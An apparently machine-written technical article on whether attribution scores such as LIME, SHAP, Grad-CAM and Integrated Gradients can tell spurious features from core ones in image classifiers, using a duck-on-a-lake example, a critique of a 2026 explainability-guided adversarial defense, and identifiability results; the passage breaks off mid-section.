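# Whether attribution scores can tell spurious features from relevant ones in image classifiers

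## Attribution scores and the meaning of a spurious feature

An attribution method takes a trained classifier and a single input, and gives each part of the input an attribution score, a number that estimates how much that part contributed to one output of the classifier. For image classifiers, the parts are pixels or small patches, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over the image. Engineers use these heatmaps to explain individual predictions, debug models, and check whether a classifier has come to depend on something that has little to do with what it should recognise.

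An image classifier learns from labelled examples and can use any pattern that correlates with a label to predict it. *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Because most photographs of cows show green pasture, the network can learn to treat pasture as a sign of a cow and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. The pasture is a spurious feature, meaning a pattern that correlates with the label in the data but is not part of the labelled object. The cow's muzzle is a core feature because it is part of the cow.

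Some researchers hope to identify spurious features directly from attributions, by flagging any feature whose score, gradient or instability exceeds a fixed threshold. Whether this can work depends on what the scores measure and what "spurious" means, neither of which is obvious.

### A duck on a lake

Suppose a classifier F gives any photograph a score between 0 and 1 for the label "duck". One photograph shows a duck standing in the shallows of a lake, with its head, its feet and the water visible. Someone covers these three regions with grey in every possible combination and records the scores (the numbers are invented).

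| Regions left visible | Output for "duck" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0 |
| feet | 0.1 |
| head | 0.4 |
| water | 0.6 |
| head and feet | 0.5 |
| feet and water | 0.7 |
| head and water | 0.9 |
| all three | 0.9 |

The table shows how much the classifier relies on each region, meaning how much the output changes when someone adds, removes or alters that region. Covering the water lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5. Covering the head lowers it less, and covering the feet doesn't lower it. For an image of an empty lake, the output is 0.6.

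The duck example is realistic. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, includes the class "drake", and an ordinary network classified drakes with 95.4% accuracy. When Singla and Feizi added mild noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, accuracy fell by at least 41.5%, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%.

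Eight test images cover every combination of three regions. A real photograph has many thousands of pixels, so nobody can test every combination. Attribution methods use less computation to summarise how the classifier would respond across these combinations, and they do not all give the same summary.

### How the methods compute a score

The oldest of the common scores is the input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman turned into a heatmap in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). It is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. In the notation of *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016),

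$$s_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel value and $S_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, before the final step that converts raw scores to probabilities. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every pixel at once. Its absolute size is the sensitivity.

A gradient can mislead because it describes only the slope at the photograph itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The lake could affect the classifier in the same way. If the photograph shows more water than the network needs for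 its prediction, slightly changing the shade of blue would not change the output, but removing the lake would change it a great deal.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the photograph $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

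In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is right. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero at black pixels, so the black feathers of a duck's head would score zero however much the classifier relied on them.

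Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of pattern detectors, and each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording where its pattern turned up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer. They compute the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of each feature map $A^k$, and average over the map's $Z$ cells to get one weight per map:

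$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

The ReLU removes negative values because only regions that raise the class score are of interest. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the usual reason for preferring the resulting map to pixel gradients is that pixel gradients tend to be noisy, and the deeper feature maps carry more information about the particular class. However, the map has a lower resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was 14 by 14 cells, so a duck's foot may well share a cell with the water around it.

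SHAP borrows from game theory. It treats the features as players who together earn the output, and divides the output among them by Shapley's rule. Imagine uncovering the regions one at a time in some order, and crediting each region with the change in output at the moment it appears. The Shapley value is the average credit over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[F(\text{regions before } i, \text{ and } i) - F(\text{regions before } i)\bigr]$$

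In the duck photograph, the head, feet and water can be added in six orders. The water adds 0.6 in each of the two orders where it comes first, 0.5 when it follows the head alone, 0.6 when it follows the feet alone, and 0.4 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its average is about 0.52. The same calculation gives the head 0.32 and the feet 0.07, and the three averages add up to 0.9 before rounding. The feet get a little credit even though covering them in the full photograph changes nothing, because they help when the head or the water is missing.

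Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that within a certain class of additive scores only one solution has three desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them: local accuracy (the scores add up to the output), missingness (an absent feature scores zero) and consistency (a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more). The exact values are hard to compute. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in far too many ways to evaluate, so practical versions approximate the values.

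LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, treats the classifier as a black box and needs no gradients. For an image it goes like this:

1. A segmentation algorithm cuts the photograph into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each superpixel counts as one feature.
2. LIME hides a random set of superpixels behind grey and repeats this many times. (Black, a blur, or the patch's average colour are common alternatives to grey.) A string of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which superpixels stayed visible in the altered image $z$.
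3. The classifier produces an output $F(z)$ for every altered image.
4. Each altered image gets a locality weight $\pi(z') = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. Images with little hidden count for much more than images with a lot hidden.
5. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs. Its coefficients $v$ are the attribution scores.

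Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, write the fit as a weighted regression,

$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\pi(z')\,\bigl(F(z) - v\cdot z'\bigr)^2\Bigr] + \lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

in which the last term keeps the coefficients small. The original version instead allows only a limited number of superpixels into the explanation. On the duck, a plain linear fit to all eight images (equal weights, a constant term, no penalty) gives the water 0.525, the head 0.325 and the feet 0.075. These come close to the Shapley values, but together with the constant of 0.05 they predict 0.975 for the full photograph, where the classifier in fact returns 0.9. As *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out, LIME carries no guarantee that its scores divide up the prediction exactly.

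The discrepancy is small here because the three regions interact only slightly. For a real network, the linear fit can be very different from the network it approximates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists this drawback first. LIME cannot capture some behaviour at all. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No pattern of present and absent superpixels can express that, because the tone covers the whole image.

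Several of these methods are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Tan and colleagues show that Kernel SHAP, a practical version of SHAP, is LIME's regression with different weights and no penalty. They also show that if tiny random changes to the pixels replace the grey patches, a similar regression approaches the input gradient as those changes shrink to nothing. So LIME, SHAP and the gradient differ largely in which altered photographs they compare with the original and how heavily they weight each one.

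The choice of attribution method affects the scores, and no fact about the classifier settles which method to use. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley rule splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

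### Whether the classifier relies on a feature, and whether it should

Every formula above takes as input the classifier, the photograph, and some baseline or set of altered copies, but not the meaning of the label.

Renaming the network's output from "duck" to "duck pond" doesn't change the network, so every number in the table stays the same, as does every gradient, Shapley value and LIME coefficient. But the water, which was spurious for "duck", is a core feature for "duck pond". Any test for spurious features that uses only the network and the image must therefore give the same answer under both labels, and be wrong under one of them.

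In real classifiers, too, a feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) describes an internal unit of an ImageNet network that responds to flowers. Flowers are core for the class "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore".

An attribution score is at best evidence about whether the classifier relies on the water, which experiments on the classifier can determine. The score is not evidence about whether the classifier *should* rely on the water, because that depends on facts about ducks, the labels and what the classifier is for.

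Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test of whether an attribution method works, but gave up because a strange heatmap could come from a fault in either the method or the classifier. When a test alters the image, the output may also drop simply because the network wasn't trained on photographs with grey holes in them. This problem applies to the duck table too, since its greyed-out photographs are nothing like what a camera produces.

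Researchers can measure a model's reliance on a feature more directly, but only if they already suspect that feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, add the suspected signal to images that the model assigns to other classes and count how often the model switches to the class associated with the signal. This count answers the first question well but does not answer the second.

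### Four definitions of "spurious"

Researchers agree on the easy examples and define the word differently.

Singla and Feizi define core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur alongside the object but are not part of it. They adopted this wording after an earlier one failed. They had told crowd workers that a feature is spurious if removing it would not change the label, and the workers marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. The duck's feet would have been marked as spurious for the same reason.

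Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as one that encodes the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generated the data. They add that domain experts ultimately have to decide which signals are spurious.

The literature on invariant learning, which looks for predictors that keep working when conditions change, defines the term through causes. A feature is spurious if it is not a direct cause of the label, so that its link with the label can differ from one environment (one hospital, say, or one camera) to the next. Singla and Feizi offer a closely related formal version in an appendix: once the core features are known, the spurious feature carries no further information about the label,

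$$P(\text{label}\mid \text{core}, \text{spurious}) = P(\text{label}\mid \text{core})$$

They call this incomplete because real data may contain other confounding factors. It also explains why relying on context is tempting. The equation assumes that the core features are fully known, but in a blurred photograph of a distant bird they are not. The water then helps identify the bird, and a person would use it too.

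In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) say that spurious features are difficult to define properly, then build a definition in stages. A feature is *correlated* with a class if it often appears with the object but also appears without it. It becomes *spurious* when the classifier learns to use it. It is *harmful* when it alone makes the classifier predict the class, without the object in the picture. Their example is the bird feeder, which ImageNet classifiers label "hummingbird" even when no hummingbird is there.

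These definitions give different results for the duck example. The lake is spurious under the first, whatever the classifier does. It probably isn't under the second, because ducks live on lakes, which is why photographs of ducks contain water, and that looks like a meaningful connection. Under the third, the answer depends on where the photographs were taken. If they all come from lakes full of ducks, the link holds in every environment anyone has checked, and it breaks only when someone adds photographs from a farmyard. Under the fourth, the answer depends on the classifier. The one in the table gives an empty lake 0.6, so the water is harmful. If a classifier gave the empty lake 0.02 and ignored water elsewhere, the water would be merely correlated.

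Adebayo and colleagues use a medical case as their motivating example, in which a network detects arthritis in knee radiographs by relying on a tag that the hospital prints on the image. The tag is spurious under the first definition because it is not part of the knee. It is also spurious under the third, since the link between tag and disease reflects which patients each hospital happens to treat. (A pneumonia detector that Neuhaus and colleagues cite did badly at new hospitals for a similar reason, because it had learned to identify the hospital.) The second definition gives a less clear answer. If the tag belongs to a specialist clinic that receives the worst knees in the region, then referral is part of how the data arose, and a statistician could defend the tag as information about the patient, though few doctors would want to base a diagnosis on it. Testing for harm in the fourth sense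 would require putting the tag on images of healthy knees and seeing whether the output flips.

Below, we use "spurious" in Singla and Feizi's sense. It is not the deepest of the four senses, but it does not depend on the classifier, which is an advantage when judging attribution scores. In Neuhaus and colleagues' usage, a feature that the classifier ignores cannot be spurious, so the claim that spurious features get high scores would be partly true by definition.

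### Four combinations of score and feature

A feature can be core or spurious, and its score can be high or low. All four combinations occur.

A high score on a core feature, such as the 0.32 for the duck's head, is the desired result, but it does not guarantee a correct answer. Ribeiro and colleagues show a photograph of an acoustic guitar that a network labelled "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have.

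People usually look for a high score on a spurious feature. The lake, which scored 0.52, is one example. The best-known real example is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

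The duck's feet are a core feature with a low score, 0.07, and the classifier does make little use of them. But a core feature can also score low when the classifier depends on it heavily. This happened with gradients on the flat function, and it would happen with Integrated Gradients if the feathers and the baseline were both black.

A low score on a spurious feature can be correct or mistaken. Suppose a second arthritis network learned from radiographs on which the tag appeared equally often with healthy and diseased knees. The tag would still not be part of the knee, but it wouldn't help the network predict arthritis, so a score near zero would be correct. If the network did use the tag, a low score would mean that the method had missed it.

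A reliable indicator would have to flag the lake but not the duck's head, although both score high. It would also have to flag a spurious feature that scores low only because the attribution method failed. The score alone cannot meet even the first requirement. A cut-off of 0.4 would flag the lake, at 0.52, and pass the head, at 0.32. But if a better duck classifier had these two scores reversed, the same cut-off would flag the head and pass the lake. To get both classifiers right, a rule would need information besides the score about which region is the duck.

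## A rule that flags features by score, gradient and stability

In *Explainability-Guided Defense* (January 2026), Wang, Nayyem and colleagues proposed a rule that combines the attribution score with measures of gradient and stability, and relies on a second classifier to judge which regions matter. They wanted to protect classifiers against adversarial attacks, in which an attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but in a pattern that makes the classifier mislabel it. They argue that spurious features make such attacks easier. If so, a training procedure that finds these features and stops the network from using them should also make the network harder to fool.

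*Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (Nayyem, Rakin and Wang, 2024) had already used the same three measurements, but without the second classifier.

### The three conditions

The rule flags feature $j$ of an image if at least one of these conditions holds:

$$|v_j|>\tau \quad\text{or}\quad \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\right|>\epsilon \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{Var}\bigl(v_j^{(1)},\dots,v_j^{(N)}\bigr)>\delta$$

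Here $v_j$ is the feature's LIME score, and the superscripts number $N$ slightly altered copies of the image, each with its own LIME score for that feature. The user sets the thresholds tau, epsilon and delta in advance. (The 2026 paper prints a "for all" sign between the conditions, but its text and the 2024 version both show that "or" is meant.)

Wang and colleagues call the three faults irrelevance, sensitivity and instability. Sensitivity is clearly linked to attacks, since a large input gradient means that a small change in the image can change the output a lot. They define instability but give little argument for why it is a fault.

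The duck's head should have a high score, so a high score alone can't show that a feature is irrelevant. They define an irrelevant feature as one that scores disproportionately high although it lacks semantic relevance. To judge relevance, they use the attributions of a second classifier, the reference model, as a guide to what matters. Their reference model is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network that they describe as well trained and more interpretable. They compare the two networks' LIME maps and count a patch as spurious if the first network scores it above tau and the ResNet-50 doesn't support that score. They make a similar comparison for sensitivity but not for instability.

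### From flags to training

The flags feed into a loop that retrains the network:

1. Train a network on the ordinary images. In the experiments this is a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50.
2. Compute the LIME scores, gradients and variances, and flag every feature that meets a condition.
3. Mask the flagged features by setting their values to zero.
4. Retrain the network with the loss $L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$.
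5. Return to step 2 with the new network, and stop when its robustness levels off or its heatmaps settle on regions relevant to the class.

The first term of the loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second is the same penalty on images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the same small amount, the attack size, in whichever direction increases the error. Training on such images is adversarial training. The third term is a gradient penalty, the average squared gradient over the set $\mathcal F$ of flagged features:

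$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal F}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

If the rule flags the lake in the duck photograph, masking replaces the water with black, and the penalty discourages the network from responding to small changes in the water's pixels. Neither step guarantees that the network will ignore lakes. A network trained only on ducks above black areas never learns to disregard water, and if most duck photographs are masked the same way, the black area could become a clue to the label. The gradient penalty can also miss reliance on the lake, because the gradient may be zero at that photograph, as in the flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues.

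The adversarial training in the 2026 formulas doesn't use the flags, because FGSM alters every pixel. Nayyem and colleagues mention the option of restricting the attack to flagged features.

### Whether the rule spares the duck's head

Neither the printed formula nor the step-by-step algorithm includes a reference model. The algorithm's inputs are the network, the training data, LIME, the three thresholds and the two weights $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. The exemption for features that the ResNet-50 supports appears only in the prose.

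In the duck example with tau at 0.3, the printed formula, which lacks the exemption, flags both the water (0.52) and the head (0.32), so the next round of training blacks out both. With the exemption, the formula does not flag the head as long as the ResNet-50 also gives it weight.

So the judgement of relevance rests on the reference model, and the paper leaves this part vague. It doesn't specify how high the ResNet-50 must score a patch in order to support it, or which images the ResNet-50 learned from. The training images matter because a second network that learned from the same photographs of ducks on lakes may rely on water too, in which case the check would exempt the lake. (ResNet-50 networks do have spurious features of their own.)

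The check can also flag a core feature. Suppose the smaller network recognises ducks by the bill and the ResNet-50 recognises them by the plumage. The bill then scores high in the smaller network and low in the ResNet-50, so the rule flags it. Disagreement between the two networks is evidence of a spurious feature only if the reference model is usually right where they differ.

Joining the conditions with "or" produces more wrong flags. If each condition wrongly flagged 10% of core features, independently of the others, the three together would flag $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%. Requiring all three conditions would reduce this to 0.1%, but the rule would then miss a lake with a high, steady score and a flat gradient.

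The theoretical part of the paper also uses LIME scores in a way that is hard to reconcile with the rule. Wang and colleagues define an alignment measure, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the vector of absolute LIME scores. They interpret low alignment as a sign of vulnerability, because the network is then sensitive to features that LIME did not identify as important. A high score therefore marks a feature the network should respond to under this measure, but is a reason to suppress the feature under the printed rule. The measure also has a technical problem, because absolute scores are never negative but gradients can be. A network that responds only to the high-scoring pixels, positively to half of them and equally strongly but negatively to the rest, can have an alignment of zero.

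### Patches, pixels and positions

LIME usually gives one score to a whole superpixel, while each gradient value is for one colour channel of one pixel. The rule uses the same index $j$ for both, as if they described the same object.

The images in the experiments measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image has 3,072 gradients. If LIME divided such an image into 50 patches, there would be 50 scores and about 60 gradients per patch. Anyone applying the rule has to convert between the two, but neither paper specifies how, and the choice affects the flags. If one gradient in a patch is 0.5, the other 59 are 0.01 and epsilon is 0.1, the patch is over the threshold by its largest gradient but well under it by its average, 0.018. Testing each input value separately would flag a single value and leave the rest of the patch in place.

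The formulas could also mean that every input value is its own LIME feature. The printed regression would then need at least 3,073 altered versions of each photograph to determine its coefficients, because it has one coefficient for each of the 3,072 input values, a constant, and no penalty to keep the coefficients small.

Nayyem and colleagues flag features image by image, then merge the flags into a single set. If a feature is a position in the image, the merged set makes little sense, since a position that shows water in one photograph may show a duck's head in another. The set would also grow quickly. If each position had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a condition in each image, almost every position would be in the merged set after 10,000 images. The 2026 paper also uses a single flagged set and a single mask, and doesn't explain whether each image gets its own.

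### A robustness bound with a missing term

Wang and colleagues support their method with a lower bound on the size of any attack that changes the label. Let $S_y$ be the network's raw score for the correct label and $S_k$ its raw score for a rival label. A successful attack has to close the gap between them. If the network is roughly linear near the image, the smallest successful attack $\Delta_{\min}$ satisfies

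$$\Delta_{\min} \;\ge\; \min_{k\neq y}\frac{S_y(x)-S_k(x)}{\lVert\nabla (S_y-S_k)(x)\rVert_q}$$

The norm in the denominator measures how fast the gap can shrink, and $q$ depends on how the attack's size is measured. For attacks like FGSM, which limit the change to each input value, $q=1$ and the norm is the sum of the absolute gradients.

The paper's final bound has a different denominator, $\lVert\nabla S_y(x)\odot(1-m)\rVert_q$, where $m$ is 1 for flagged features, 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This removes the flagged features from the calculation entirely. The justification is an assumption that every flagged gradient is at most epsilon. But a small gradient is not zero, and an attacker can exploit all the small gradients at once. With 1,000 flagged inputs and gradients up to 0.01, the missing term can be as large as

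$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$$

Suppose a linear classifier has a constant rival score, a gap of 0.3, and unflagged inputs whose absolute gradients add up to 10. Suppose also that it has 1,000 flagged inputs with a gradient of 0.01 each, which add up to another 10. According to the printed bound, no attack smaller than 0.3/10 = 0.03 can change the label. But an attack of size 0.015 closes the gap, because 0.015 × (10 + 10) = 0.3. If the rule flagged every input, the bound's denominator would be zero and the classifier would appear immune to attacks of any size.

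The training loss doesn't prevent this, because $L_{\text{reg}}$ averages the squared gradients over the flagged set. For example, 1,000 gradients of 0.01 produce a penalty of only 0.0001 before weighting. The omission matters less for attacks measured by Euclidean length, where $q=2$. The same flagged gradients then have a norm of about 0.32, and the squares of this norm and the norm of the remaining gradients add up to the square of the total norm.

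Adding the missing term back would repair this part of the bound, but the final version also drops the rival's gradient. If the rival score rose as fast as the correct score fell, the gap would close twice as quickly. The bound also assumes that flagged features have LIME scores of at most tau and gradients of at most epsilon, while the rule flags features for exceeding those values. Taken literally, these assumptions limit the bound to features flagged only for instability, but perhaps Wang and colleagues mean the values after retraining.

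Even a corrected bound would not help to identify spurious features. Suppressing the gradient on the duck's head shrinks the denominator just as suppressing it on the lake does. The bound reflects the idea that a flatter network is harder to attack, and this holds whichever features the network no longer responds to.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small colour photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. CIFAR-10-C contains versions of the CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The tests use FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes many small steps while staying within the attack size. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures come from the 2026 paper, except those for PGD at attack size 0.03 on CIFAR-10, which only Nayyem and colleagues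 report.

| Images | Attack and size | Ordinary training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.01 | 54.29 | 72.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.03 | 21.95 | 50.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.01 | 44.06 | 71.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.03 | 2.81 | 39.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM, 0.01 | 30.41 | 43.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM, 0.03 | 11.38 | 24.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 0.01 | 23.06 | 41.96 |
| CIFAR-10-C, mean | FGSM, 0.01 | 70.30 | 87.15 |
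| CIFAR-10-C, mean | PGD, 0.01 | 50.47 | 84.81 |

These are large gains, but adversarial training might account for all of them. The refined network was trained on FGSM images and the baseline wasn't, so it would probably do better under FGSM even if every flag were wrong. Neither paper reports results for a network with adversarial training but no masking or gradient penalty. Another useful control would flag the same number of features at random, to test whether the choice of features matters.

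Such comparisons are feasible. *Towards Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a method that combines adversarial training with terms against spurious correlations. Its supplement reports that each added term has a weight of 1.0 and that all the methods compared use the same training strategy, number of epochs and optimiser settings. In *Explainability-Driven Defense* (2025), Wang, Uddin and colleagues, from the research group behind the LIME rule, compared three variants of one component, the masking, which they guided with Grad-CAM instead of LIME. But the outcome was again accuracy under attack. All three variants improved it under FGSM, and a blurred mask gave the largest gain under PGD.

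The two LIME papers also omit the values of tau, epsilon, delta and the weights $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, which someone would need to repeat the flagging. Neither paper reports what share of features the rule flagged. The 2026 paper's conclusion refers to ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes, but the paper presents none.

It is equally unclear what the ResNet-50 contributes. Every CIFAR-10 number in Wang and colleagues' text matches the 2024 paper to the second decimal, although the 2024 method had no reference model. The 2024 loop also treats masking, gradient penalty and adversarial training as alternatives, while the 2026 loop applies all three. So these numbers are not evidence that checking against a reference model improves anything.

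Nayyem and colleagues report that refinement lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 87% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from about 61% to 55% on CIFAR-100. They attribute the drop to the extra constraints, which they say push the network towards more meaningful features. But adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy by itself, so the drop doesn't show which features the network stopped using.

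The CIFAR-10-C results are hard to interpret, although they look like the best evidence of better generalisation. The 2026 table covers 12 of the 19 corruptions, each combined with an attack. The 2024 paper describes accuracy on corrupted images without an attack, where the refined network settled slightly below the baseline, at around 70%. Yet the same paper reports 90.72% for the refined network on images with altered brightness under a PGD attack, even though an attack should lower accuracy. Similarly, the 2026 average on corrupted images under attack is 87.15%, well above the 72.59% on uncorrupted images under the same attack. Perhaps the networks in these tests had different training data, but neither paper explains the differences.

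Most importantly, neither paper measures reliance on spurious features. No experiment swaps the background behind an object, adds a suspected feature to images of another class, or checks whether the flagged patches lie outside the object. Wang and colleagues show LIME maps in which InceptionV3, a network they call robust, attends to more sensible regions than a baseline. But InceptionV3 has a different architecture from the ResNet-18 they refine, so the maps can't isolate the effect of robustness. Accuracy under attack can't replace this measurement, because adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on backgrounds.

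### Training with regions that people choose

An older family of methods uses a similar gradient penalty but takes the decision about relevance from people. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start with a mask $A$ that is 1 wherever an input should not affect the label of a given image. They add to the loss the squared gradients at those inputs:

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2$$

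where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $n$, and $d$ numbers the inputs.

Decoy MNIST consists of images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square gives away the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test, and this drop measures how much it relied on the square. When the network was trained with the penalty and a mask covering the squares, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as on unaltered digits, which shows that the penalty reduced this reliance.

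Another of their experiments shows why the mask has to come from outside the data. They made tiny images in which two rules each predicted the label perfectly: whether the four corner pixels had the same colour, and whether three pixels in the top row had different colours. With ordinary training, the network consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. Nothing in the data made one rule more genuine than the other, so only the annotation could determine which one the network should use.

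Ross and colleagues also have a version that needs no annotation, and it is the method most similar to the 2026 rule. It trains a network, marks every input whose gradient is at least a set fraction (often 0.67) of the largest one, and then penalises those inputs while training another network. Repeating this yields several networks that use different features. On Decoy MNIST a single repetition restored the baseline accuracy, although in some cases the network used the grey squares again by the last repetition. The threshold only identifies which inputs the previous network used, and Ross and colleagues leave it to an expert to inspect the networks and decide which one relies on appropriate features.

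A penalty on the gradient at a single photograph still allows the network to be steep nearby. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of the image:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<r}\bigl\lVert m\odot\nabla_x F(x+m\odot\xi)\bigr\rVert_2$$

Here $m$ marks the region to suppress, $\xi$ is a change confined to that region, and $r$ limits the size of the change. If this maximum is small, no change within the limit can move the output far. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for complex networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, by a search like an adversarial attack, or by computing a guaranteed upper bound.

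They report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the predefined group of images it classifies least accurately. The table gives this percentage for ordinary training, the 2017 penalty, and the version with a guaranteed limit.

| Images | Region to suppress | Ordinary | 2017 penalty | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | grey square | 22.39 | 85.43 | 94.70 |
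| Decoy DERM (skin images) | added coloured square | 48.39 | 68.32 | 78.11 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | coloured patches | 51.66 | 63.00 | 71.52 |
| Plant leaves | background | 52.53 | 64.80 | 82.25 |

Some of these results vary a lot between training runs. For example, the 2017 penalty has a standard deviation of 20.6 points on the plant images. On the skin lesions, the random-sampling version scored 78.15%, better than the guaranteed one. The comparison is still more informative than accuracy under attack, because the groups show whether a network fails when the suppressed feature no longer points to the right answer. In the ISIC data, about half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and ordinary networks learn to use the patch.

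Some masks were made automatically. The squares in the two decoy datasets have known positions, and software separated the plant leaves from their background. But people, not the software, decided that the corner square or the background should not matter.

Mask quality mattered. Ghitu and colleagues damaged the masks on the two decoy datasets in four ways: moving them far from the right place, shifting them slightly, shrinking them and enlarging them. Shrinking had little effect. Enlarging did the most harm, because the masks then covered core features and training suppressed those too. A threshold that flags the duck's head along with the lake makes the same kind of error.

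## What proofs say about identifying spurious features from scores

In the tiny images that Ross and colleagues made, two rules predicted the label equally well, and only an annotation could show which one the network should use. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. For any labelled dataset, there is a second possible account of how the data arose, in which a spurious feature and a genuine one swap roles.

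The proofs use "spurious" in the causal sense, for features that aren't direct causes of the label. In their main example, this matches Singla and Feizi's sense, because whatever determines the label is also what the label is about.

### Two histories behind one dataset

The example uses images of handwritten digits. Each image has a shape (a 0 or a 1), a colour (red or green) and a label. The shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced such data:

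- **Labels from shape.** A coin flip picks the shape. The label follows the shape, with an error 25% of the time. The colour then follows the label, 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another.
- **Labels from colour.** A coin flip picks the colour. The label follows the colour, with an error 15% of the time. The shape then follows the label, 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another.

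If half the images come from each environment, both processes produce the same mixture.

| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

Colour is spurious under the first process and core under the second. The best classifier, however, is the same for both, because it depends only on these shares. Let $x_1$ (shape) and $x_2$ (colour) be 1 when they point to label 1, and −1 when they point to label 0. The two features err independently of each other, so their evidence adds up:

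$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid x_1,x_2)}{P(Y=0\mid x_1,x_2)} = x_1\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}+x_2\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.10\,x_1+1.73\,x_2$$

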